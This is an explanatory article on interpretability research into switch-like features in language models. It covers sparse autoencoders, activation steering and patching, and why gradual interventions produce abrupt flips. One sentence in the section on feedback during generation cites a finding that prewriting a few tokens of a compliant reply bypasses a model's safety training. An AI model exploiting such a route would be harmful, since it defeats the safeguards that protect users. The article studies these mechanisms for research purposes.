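# Why interpretability tools struggle to explain switch-like features in large language models

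## What a feature is and how researchers turn one up or down

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers design the training process but not the abilities that result, and they mostly do not know the mechanisms behind those abilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides much of the field's work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. One common test is to change a part while the model runs and see whether and how the output changes.

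A feature is switch-like if a gradual change in its strength produces an abrupt change in behaviour. Not much happens until the change reaches a certain size, and then the model may answer in another language, adopt another persona or stop making sense. How strongly such a flip supports a claim about causes depends on exactly what the researchers changed and what they measured, however convincing the flip looks.

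### One token through a transformer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "Rome is the capital of", a decent model should give "Italy" a high probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the path from prompt to prediction in a transformer, the standard design for language models, as mostly a long series of additions.

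The model first looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, that is, a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which the model carries forward for each token. Every layer adds to the stream twice:

x_mid = x + attention(x, and the streams of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each block only adds to the stream, so a later block has to add the opposite of what an earlier block added in order to cancel it.

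The attention block moves information between tokens through several heads. At the token "of", each head computes a weight for every token so far (the weights sum to one), multiplies each token's stream by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream of "of". This is how information about "Rome" can reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

The feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and it contains the neurons. Each neuron has two fixed vectors, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call its key weight and its value weight. The block takes the dot product of the stream with the key weight (multiply the two lists number by number, then sum), which measures how well the stream matches that pattern. A non-linear function turns the result into the neuron's activation. A simple example of such a function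 is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then contributes its value weight, multiplied by its activation:

feedforward(x_mid) = n₁·v₁ + n₂·v₂ + n₃·v₃ + …

Here n is an activation and v is a value weight. Many recent models use a gated version of the function, but each neuron still contributes one fixed direction scaled by one number. Raising a neuron's activation by hand therefore pushes the residual stream along that neuron's direction.

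The model normalises the stream before each block. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and others use, only divides by the root mean square. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their equations for simplicity. That is fine for many purposes but risky here, because normalisation gives each block a vector of roughly constant length, however long the stream has become. The effect of a push therefore depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream.

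After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. If the only candidates were "Italy" with a logit of 3 and "France" with a logit of 1, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The software then takes the most probable token or samples one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An early choice can therefore affect much of the text that follows. For example, a reply that opens with "Je" will very likely continue in French.

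### Neurons, directions and features

A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers of the residual stream. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI of three neurons. A researcher has it process cats in various contexts and averages the activations, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction". The dot product of another activation with a unit vector in that direction measures how much "cat" the activation contains.

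Features are hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined as a property of the input, or of the planned output, that the model represents. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that features correspond to directions in the model's activation space. Its classic support comes from word vectors: subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris".

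Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that the same is true of attention heads. This makes features harder to study than if each had its own neuron. There was some reason to hope for one neuron per feature, since the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons' axes special, whereas the residual stream has no preferred axes.

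The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

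Features in the pentagon also interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two corners further away. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s. But when two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity matters so much. In real models the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they need not be zero. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy geometry carries over to real networks.

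### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover them from the activations. Since 2023, the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that learns to rewrite the language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on residual stream activations recorded at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They left Claude itself unchanged.

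The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i, and the decoder adds the feature directions back together:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder weights e, the directions d and the constants b to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes the SAE towards using few of them. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

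Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were "dead" (silent across a sample of 10 million tokens), so only about 12 million were in use.

The features were also distinct from the model's neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used those descriptions to predict activations on new text, the features scored as clearly more interpretable. Dictionaries still have their own failures, such as splitting one concept across several features.

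### Where labels come from

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no label. To get a label, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top ones have in common. The examples that Templeton and colleagues print for feature 34M/31164353 clearly suggest the label "Golden Gate Bridge". They include a park next to the bridge, a family hurrying to see it before sunset, and a comparison with another bridge of similar colour.

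To check the label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high. Weak ones were less specific and included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. It was harder to quantify how often the feature does not activate when the concept is present. As a basic check, the researchers tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language.

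Researchers may need to test a feature on several kinds of input before they can label it precisely. One feature activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also activated on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. Because it also activated on division by zero and invalid arguments, the researchers labelled it "errors in code". These tests showed what activates the feature, but the researchers had to change its activation to find out what it does. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times the maximum and gave the model a faulty program, the model produced the output the program would have had without the fault.

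Here the label and the effect agree, but that is far from guaranteed. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search SAE dictionaries, reports that many features separate two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of them steer the model reliably.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering is the simplest intervention. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

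h' = h + c·d

where h is the residual stream at some layer, d a direction of length one, and c the dose. Suppose that the stream had only three numbers, with h = (2, 3, −1) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of the two is 0.4, so the feature is barely present. A dose of 5 gives h' = (5, 3, 3), and the reading along d rises to 5.4.

The middle number is still 3 in the stream, but the next block receives a normalised copy, in which that number is smaller than before. Under RMSNorm, it falls from 1.39 before the push to 0.79 after it. With a dose of 50 it falls to 0.10, and whatever it encoded has almost vanished from the block's input. Because a large push also weakens everything else the block receives, a dose is more informative when reported relative to the length of the stream (here 3.7) than as a bare number.

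In ablation, researchers remove something from the model's computation to see what changes. They can set a component's output, or only its reading along one direction, to zero or to its average over many texts. In patching, they copy an activation, or only its reading along one direction, from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which inserting a feed-forward output from one prompt into the run on a different prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

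Along a single direction, all of these methods reduce to the same formula and differ in how researchers choose c. The table continues the example, with an assumed average reading of 1.5 and a second run with a reading of 4.

| Operation along d | Amount added, c | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a dose of 5 | 5 | (5, 3, 3) |
| Ablation to zero | −0.4 | (1.76, 3, −1.32) |
| Ablation to the average | 1.1 | (2.66, 3, −0.12) |
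| Patching from the second run | 3.6 | (4.16, 3, 1.88) |

This form of steering adds the same amount regardless of what the residual stream already contains. Ablation and patching move the reading to a target value, so the size of the change depends on the token. Templeton and colleagues steer by "clamping", which also sets a target because it holds an SAE feature at a chosen value.

Patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as usual, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) shows what restores the behaviour, while copying the other way (noising) shows what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lists denoising as a measure of sufficiency and noising as a measure of necessity. Its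 documentation also warns that ablation to zero inherently takes a model outside its normal range. A patched activation at least comes from a real run, though it may combine with the rest of the stream in a way that no text would produce. A steered activation may be unlike any from a real run, because c can be as large as the researcher likes.

### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration of steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered with something like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". With the feature clamped, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its physical form as "the iconic bridge itself".

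On 23 May the company put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), lists some typical replies. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The company had changed only the model's activations, without retraining it or giving it a hidden instruction to play a bridge.

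Anthropic concluded that features causally shape the model's behaviour as well as correlating with concepts in its input. The experiment supports this because the researchers had labelled the feature using only texts that activate it, then intervened in conversations where it was inactive. If the label had been wrong, there would have been no particular reason for the model to mention bridges.

This result is narrower than it may seem. The exchange about physical form compares the normal model only with the model at one very high dose, so it cannot show whether the change between them was gradual or abrupt. It also lacks a matched random control, meaning an equally large push along a random direction. Such a push presumably would not have made the model talk about bridges, but it might well have disturbed the model's usual account of itself. The demonstration also does not show how the model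 uses the feature when nobody is clamping it. Anthropic acknowledged that having the features does not reveal how the model uses them, and that researchers would still need to find the circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task.

### Three things that people call a switch

Descriptions of such experiments use the word "switch" for at least three different things.

An SAE feature can be off or on. Most features are exactly zero on most tokens, because the ReLU in the encoder sets negative values to zero. A newer variant, the JumpReLU, has a learned threshold for each feature. It sets values below the threshold to zero and passes values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1. Researchers built this jump into the SAE, so it isn't evidence that the underlying model has a jump at the same place, and it can't be used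 to predict what steering will do.

A behaviour can change abruptly with the dose. Suppose a model answers in French 2% of the time at doses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 97% of the time at doses 4, 5 and 6. This is the kind of abruptness that matters for a switch-like feature, and only an experiment with many doses can establish it. Someone must also read the output to tell whether the model has switched modes, as when coherent English becomes coherent French, or collapsed into repeating one word without end, which may show only that the dose was too large.

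The output may also come in only two kinds. If a model must answer yes or no, or if an experimenter sorts every reply into "refused" and "complied", any visible change will look like a flip. Suppose a push smoothly raises the logit of "yes" from 0.2 below that of "no" to 0.2 above it. If those are the only two candidates, the probability of "yes" rises gradually from 45% to 55%. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the answer changes from "no" every time to "yes" every time, even if nothing inside the model has switched.

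Rare activation and a sharp threshold in the effect on behaviour can occur together or separately. Behaviour may change quite smoothly as researchers turn up a feature that is nearly always at zero, and a neuron that is active to some degree on most tokens may still have a sharp threshold.

Sorting them out establishes whether the model's behaviour changed abruptly, but not why. Suppose that a push along a direction labelled "French" turns coherent English answers into coherent French ones at a definite dose. The model may raise this same direction whenever it answers in French without being steered. Or the direction may only overlap with the one the model uses, as superposition would lead one to expect. The push may also reach the later layers that produce French by a route that no ordinary text would activate, or it may simply suppress the English answer, leaving French as the most likely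 alternative. The transcripts could look the same in all four cases, so the switch alone would not show which explanation is right.

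## Theory: how a gradual push can produce an abrupt change

A model's behaviour can flip even if a push changes the network's internal state only gradually. A continuation that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives can be chosen every time. The first tokens of a reply then become context for the rest, which can commit the model to one language or persona. The network may also contain a real threshold, below which a unit does not respond at all. These mechanisms can occur together, but they affect the model's probabilities and activations differently, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart.

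### Competition between outputs

Suppose that a prompt has two plausible continuations, one English and one French, and that the French one trails by 4 logits. This gap is the decision margin. Suppose also that each unit of dose along a "French" direction adds 1 logit to the French continuation. With two candidates, the softmax simplifies to

p(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − 4))

where c is the dose. The quantity c − 4 is the log-odds of French, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of English. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses this identity in reverse, to work out the logit difference that will produce a chosen pair of probabilities. For 80% French and 20% English, the difference must be log 4, or about 1.4, so the dose must be 5.4.

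| Dose | Log-odds of French | Probability of French | Slope of the probability, per unit of dose | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | English |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0.105 | English |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | Tie |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | French |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | French |

The log-odds rise evenly, and the probability follows a smooth S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. As with the earlier yes-or-no answer, greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) makes the output flip abruptly, here at dose 4. Even the sigmoid can look like a jump if the doses are widely spaced. If each unit of dose added 4 logits, the probability would climb from 12% to 88% between doses 0.5 and 1.5, and an experimenter who tested only whole-number doses could easily miss the climb.

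The constant gain of 1 logit per unit would be exact if the push went straight to the model's final matrix, because the logit difference would then be a dot product with the residual stream. In practice, later layers and normalisation intervene, so researchers have to measure it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona, and read off the logits of "Yes" and "No". They varied the dose m along a persona direction and also the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. A simple sum described the results well:

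log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. On doses left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Since the two influences add up, a push with little visible effect can change how many examples it takes to flip the model. With the made-up values b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the persona's answer becomes the more probable one at 64 examples without a push, at 36 with a dose of 1 and at 16 with a dose of 2. In the experiments, the formula predicted such crossover points well (a correlation of 0.97).

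Bigelow and colleagues interpret the push as a change in the model's prior belief and the examples as evidence, but any two influences that add to the same logit difference would give the same curve. The formula holds only for fairly small doses, and the support for it comes mostly from tests of a choice between two words. Steering had no clear effect on one model they tried, phi-4-mini-instruct.

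They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can hide abrupt changes because prompts differ in their margins. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) notes that some prompts need only a small shift in the logit difference for a significant change. If three prompts have margins of 1, 4 and 7, greedy decoding flips them at doses of 1, 4 and 7. Averaged over thousands of prompts, the behaviour could look gradual even though every reply flipped abruptly.

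### Many tokens and very large doses

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, which matters at higher doses. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, each token's logit changes at a constant rate as the dose rises. The rate is higher for tokens more typical of texts with the concept than of the comparison texts. They proved that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that only the tokens with the highest rate keep becoming more probable.

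The same competition can produce a mode switch at one dose and a collapse at a higher one. In an example with two possible French tokens, the English logit stays at 4, while "Je" starts at 0 and gains 1 per unit of dose, and "oui" starts at −4 and gains 1.5. "Je" has a probability of 47% at dose 4 and 67% at dose 6. The two French tokens are equally likely at dose 8, and "oui" reaches 88% at dose 12. The total probability of French rises throughout, but by dose 12 the model may write nothing except "oui".

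Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found the rise and fall of individual token probabilities in real language models. They sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every dose and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept mostly followed a sigmoid. In some of the exceptions, a punctuation mark had become the most probable token, and the replies degenerated. Counting replies can miss increases in a token's probability at low doses. A token whose probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, will probably still not appear as the first token in any of 32 replies.

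The log-odds cannot keep changing linearly with dose, if only because of normalisation. In the limit of very large doses, only the push is left in the normalised stream, so the logits no longer depend on the prompt. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of complete answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and measured the difference between their log-probabilities at each dose. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this difference changed roughly linearly at small doses, then curved, and finally levelled off.

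They propose that a large push moves activations away from the region that training made typical, which is where later layers can process them reliably. A formula based on this idea explained over 95% of the variance in most settings. But the formula has up to nine adjustable constants, so a good fit to a smooth curve is fairly weak evidence for the explanation.

### Feedback during generation

So far the example covers a single choice of token. In a whole reply, French text makes more French likely. Suppose that each French token so far adds 2 to the log-odds of French and each English token subtracts 2:

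log-odds of French = c − 4 + 2 × (French tokens − English tokens)

At dose 4, the first token is equally likely to be French or English. If it is French, the next token is 88% likely to be French, and after two French tokens the probability that the third is French is 98%. About 43% of sampled replies are entirely French and another 43% are entirely English. The remaining 14% mix the two, usually only in the first few tokens. Without the feedback, a reply of 100 tokens would contain about 50 French tokens in random order.

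| Dose | First token is French | Reply settles into French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 94% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.9% |

Feedback makes the curve somewhat steeper, but it has a larger effect on individual replies. At dose 2, about one reply in sixteen is almost entirely French, whereas without feedback every reply would be about one-eighth French. Someone who samples one reply per dose may see English at dose 3, French at 4, English at 5 and French at 6, and think they are seeing an erratic switch.

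The commitment can also persist after the push stops. If the researcher stops steering after three French tokens, the log-odds of French are −4 + 6 = 2, and about 94% of such replies stay in French. Real models show a similar effect. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering at that token alone often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steering LLaMA 3.1-8B at a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering at every token.

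But these results do not establish that the effect runs through the text. The model caches the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the altered activations can also affect later tokens directly. *VERS* (2026) compares the two routes in a reasoning model, steering it at paragraph breaks to reduce expressions of doubt. In 789 answers, steering changed the probabilities of tokens immediately after a steered break by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed very little. If it had any lasting effect in this experiment, that effect presumably came mainly from the words the model had already written.

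Text can have such an effect without steering. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues' finding that a few prewritten tokens of a compliant reply are enough to bypass a model's safety training. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that first tokens such as "First" and "Okay" persistently influence how long a model reasons, though neither word specifies a length. *Blink of an eye* (2025) calls the few steps in which features of the final output emerge "critical windows" and gives a general theory of them that also covers image generators.

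*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the first token shaped the content of the rest of the reply, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved GSM8K maths problems about equally often with any of its 20 most probable first tokens. Feedback therefore more plausibly explains a change of language or persona than a change in whether the answer is correct.

### Thresholds inside the network

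A unit inside the network may not respond to a small push at all. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x − 3) and its input x starts at 0, a push of 2 leaves the output at 0, while a push of 4 raises it to 1. The output rises continuously once x passes 3, but later weights can make the effect of that rise very steep. Suppose the push affects the choice of language only through this unit, which adds 5 times its output to the French logit. The log-odds of French stay at −4 (a probability of 1.8%) for pushes up to 3, then rise to 1 (73%) at a push of 4 and 6 (99.8%) at a push of 5.

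The dose at which this happens depends on the prompt. If the text already brings x to 2, the unit starts to respond at a dose of 1. Attention is another source of sharp changes, because a head's weights come from a softmax over the tokens. If one token's score is 4 below another's, a push that adds 4 to the lower score raises that token's weight from 1.8% to 50%, and the head begins to copy different information.

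A feature may also be on by default unless another feature inhibits it, as in the known-entity circuit discussed later. Suppose the default feature's activation is max(0, 2 − k), where k is the activation of the inhibiting feature. At k = 5 the default feature is off. Lowering k to 3 changes nothing, but lowering it to 1 turns the default feature on. A researcher who does this switches on a behaviour by turning down a feature that does not represent it, and could easily mislabel that feature.

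It is risky to infer a threshold just because a small push fails and a large one works. For example, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in activation when the prompt demonstrated the task correctly. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and all later ones. Vectors only as long as that typical change had very little effect.

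However, small pushes would also appear to have almost no effect if the response were proportional to the push. A push one seventy-seventh as large would produce an effect of 0.7% instead of 54%, and a push one twenty-sixth as large would produce about 3% instead of 82%. Showing that there is a threshold would require responses to intermediate pushes that are clearly out of proportion to their size.

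*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence. It maps what happens as activations move along directions between English, Chinese and Greek. The map has a separate region for each language, and the English region is the largest. A push might have little effect until it moves the activations from one region into another. Activation plateaus, discussed in the next section, are a more direct test of this idea.

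### Why local slopes misjudge large pushes

Some tools estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. They compute the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to every activation, and multiply it by the intended change. This is called gradient attribution. It is attractive because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components, whereas patching needs a separate run for each. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) writes the estimate for steering as

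change in output ≈ dose × slope along the direction

and states it only for small, local perturbations. Returning to the competition between English and French, the slope of the probability is p × (1 − p), or 0.018 per unit at dose 0. A straight line therefore predicts about 16% at dose 8, where the true value is 98%. The slope at dose 8 is also 0.018, so a researcher who starts there and considers removing the push would expect a fall from 98% to 84%. The probability would actually fall to 1.8%.

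The usual term for this problem is saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as a slope near zero around an input, even though the output is sensitive to that input over a wider range. Switching from probabilities to log-odds solves the problem here, because the slope is then 1 everywhere and the line correctly predicts −4 + 8 = 4. It does not help with the threshold unit, whose slope at dose 0 is exactly zero on either scale, so gradient attribution would predict that no push, however large, has an effect.

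Slopes can also distort comparisons between prompts. If one prompt has a margin of 4 and another a margin of 1, the slopes of their probabilities at dose 0 are 0.018 and 0.197. The second prompt looks eleven times as steerable, though the push adds the same number of logits to both. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) avoids ratios of slopes because they depend on the dose and fail near a ceiling. It instead measures how far one dose-response curve is shifted from another along the dose axis. For these two prompts the shift is 3 units, the difference between their margins.

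Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient attribution missed many important components that feed into attention scores. When a head already gives one token almost all its weight, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, but a large change can shift the head's attention to another token. Recomputing the attention softmax for the actual change, and using a linear approximation only for the rest of the model, greatly reduced the misses.

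*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that when several tokens supply the same information, the gradient of an attention score can be close to zero even if the output depends strongly on the attention weight. Raising one token's score takes weight away from the others, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

A more general remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the whole path from the starting activation to the final one. Averaging the slopes at doses 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives 0.121 per unit, so the estimate for dose 8 is 98.5%, very close to the true value. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found that this method was much less affected by saturation than a single gradient multiplied by the input. It takes more computation, and because the average does not show where along the path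 the change occurred, researchers still need to look at the individual doses to find a threshold.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

At every dose, the most useful experiment records the log-odds of the first token, the activations in later layers, and the complete replies.

| Mechanism | Log-odds of the first token | Later activations on the same text | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between outputs | Rise evenly | Change evenly | Greedy replies flip when the log-odds cross zero |
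| Feedback | May rise evenly | May change evenly | Sampled replies at one dose fall into two groups |
| Threshold inside the network | Flat, then steep | Flat, then steep | Flip soon after the threshold |

If the log-odds rise evenly while the frequency of the behaviour jumps, the jump probably arises at the output stage. A jump in the hidden activations suggests that it arises inside the network, provided that the researcher gives the model the same text at every strength of push. Otherwise, the later layers may change simply because the input now includes French that the model has generated. To test for this feedback, the researcher can write the first few French words by hand, leave out the push, and check whether the model continues in French.

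*CBMAS* (2026) illustrates the output-stage pattern with a direction for reassurance. As the dose increased, the logit difference between supportive tokens and others rose continuously, including at a dose of about zero, where supportive tokens overtook the others in the ranking. That change in ranking looks like a tipping point. Pushes along random and orthogonal directions left the logit difference flat.

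The log-odds need checking as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots the average logit difference at seven doses, but also counts the examples that a push moves in the wrong direction, which the average would hide. Even when the score crosses zero, the target behaviour may not have taken over. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) steered code models from Python towards other programming languages and found that several crossings occurred at doses where the generated code had already degraded. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Rust, the score went from −0.917 at a dose of 1 to +0.001 at a dose of 2, then stayed at almost exactly zero, as one would expect if the model had stopped writing Python without starting to write Rust.

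An even rise in log-odds also does not show whether the push changed the information that later layers use or only favoured a particular answer. To distinguish the two, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves. They then edited the internal representation of the state, without changing the written text, and checked the next step. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the move, the result changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

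## Small perturbations: where the network ignores a push and where it responds

The output stage can turn a gradual change in the logits into an abrupt change in the text, so an abrupt change in the text does not show that the network itself has a threshold. To look for one, researchers make a small change to the residual stream at an early layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the activations near the end have moved. That distance would grow in proportion to the size of the change in a linear network, but in trained language models it often stays small at first and then rises steeply.

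### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) described this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They gave the model ten-token passages of web text, changed the last token's residual stream as it entered the second layer, and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. In one version, they rotated the activation without changing its length. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and this flat range is called an activation plateau.

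Heimersheim and Mendel measured change with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in logits, so almost any response looks flat at the start. If two tokens are equally likely, shifting their logit difference by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, while a shift of 1 gives 0.12, about a hundred times as much. The comparison with artificial activations is therefore better evidence than the flat start alone. Heimersheim and Mendel drew the artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones (the covariance describes how the numbers vary together). When they applied the same pushes to the artificial activations, the divergence rose immediately. Real and artificial activations also responded differently when change was measured by the distance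 between late-layer activations, which doesn't have this bias.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, A and B, and then ran the rest of the model from 50 points on the line between them:

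A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

Janiak and colleagues gradually shifted the residual stream from its activations for one prompt, A, to those for another, B. For one dissimilar pair, the model's final activations stayed close to those for A, jumped, and then stayed close to those for B. For two sentences about a dusty book, one ending in "mist" and the other in "dust", the final activations changed almost evenly. The researchers infer that the residual stream is divided into stable regions and that similar prompts tend to share a region. But the evidence linking these regions to meaning comes from six pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

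The jump itself has broader support. Janiak and colleagues ran the same test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured the steepest slope of each curve. A response that rises evenly has a slope of 1 throughout, whereas one that stays flat for four-fifths of the way must have an average slope of 5 over the rest. The steepest slope increased with model size and with training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so plateaus come from training rather than from the architecture alone. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, though later work did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

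### How the layers build a threshold

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) followed the response through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little and sharpened the boundary between them. The size of this effect depended mainly on the number of layers between the push and the measurement, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

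This can happen without a sharp threshold in any single layer. Let x be the activation's position between two prompts, with the first at 0 and the second at 1. Suppose every layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³, which pulls it gently towards the nearer end.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.263 | 0.001 |
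| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.737 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer, about 5 after four, and about 26 after eight. A researcher searching such a network for a single component that contains the switch would not find one, because every layer contributes a little to the steepness.

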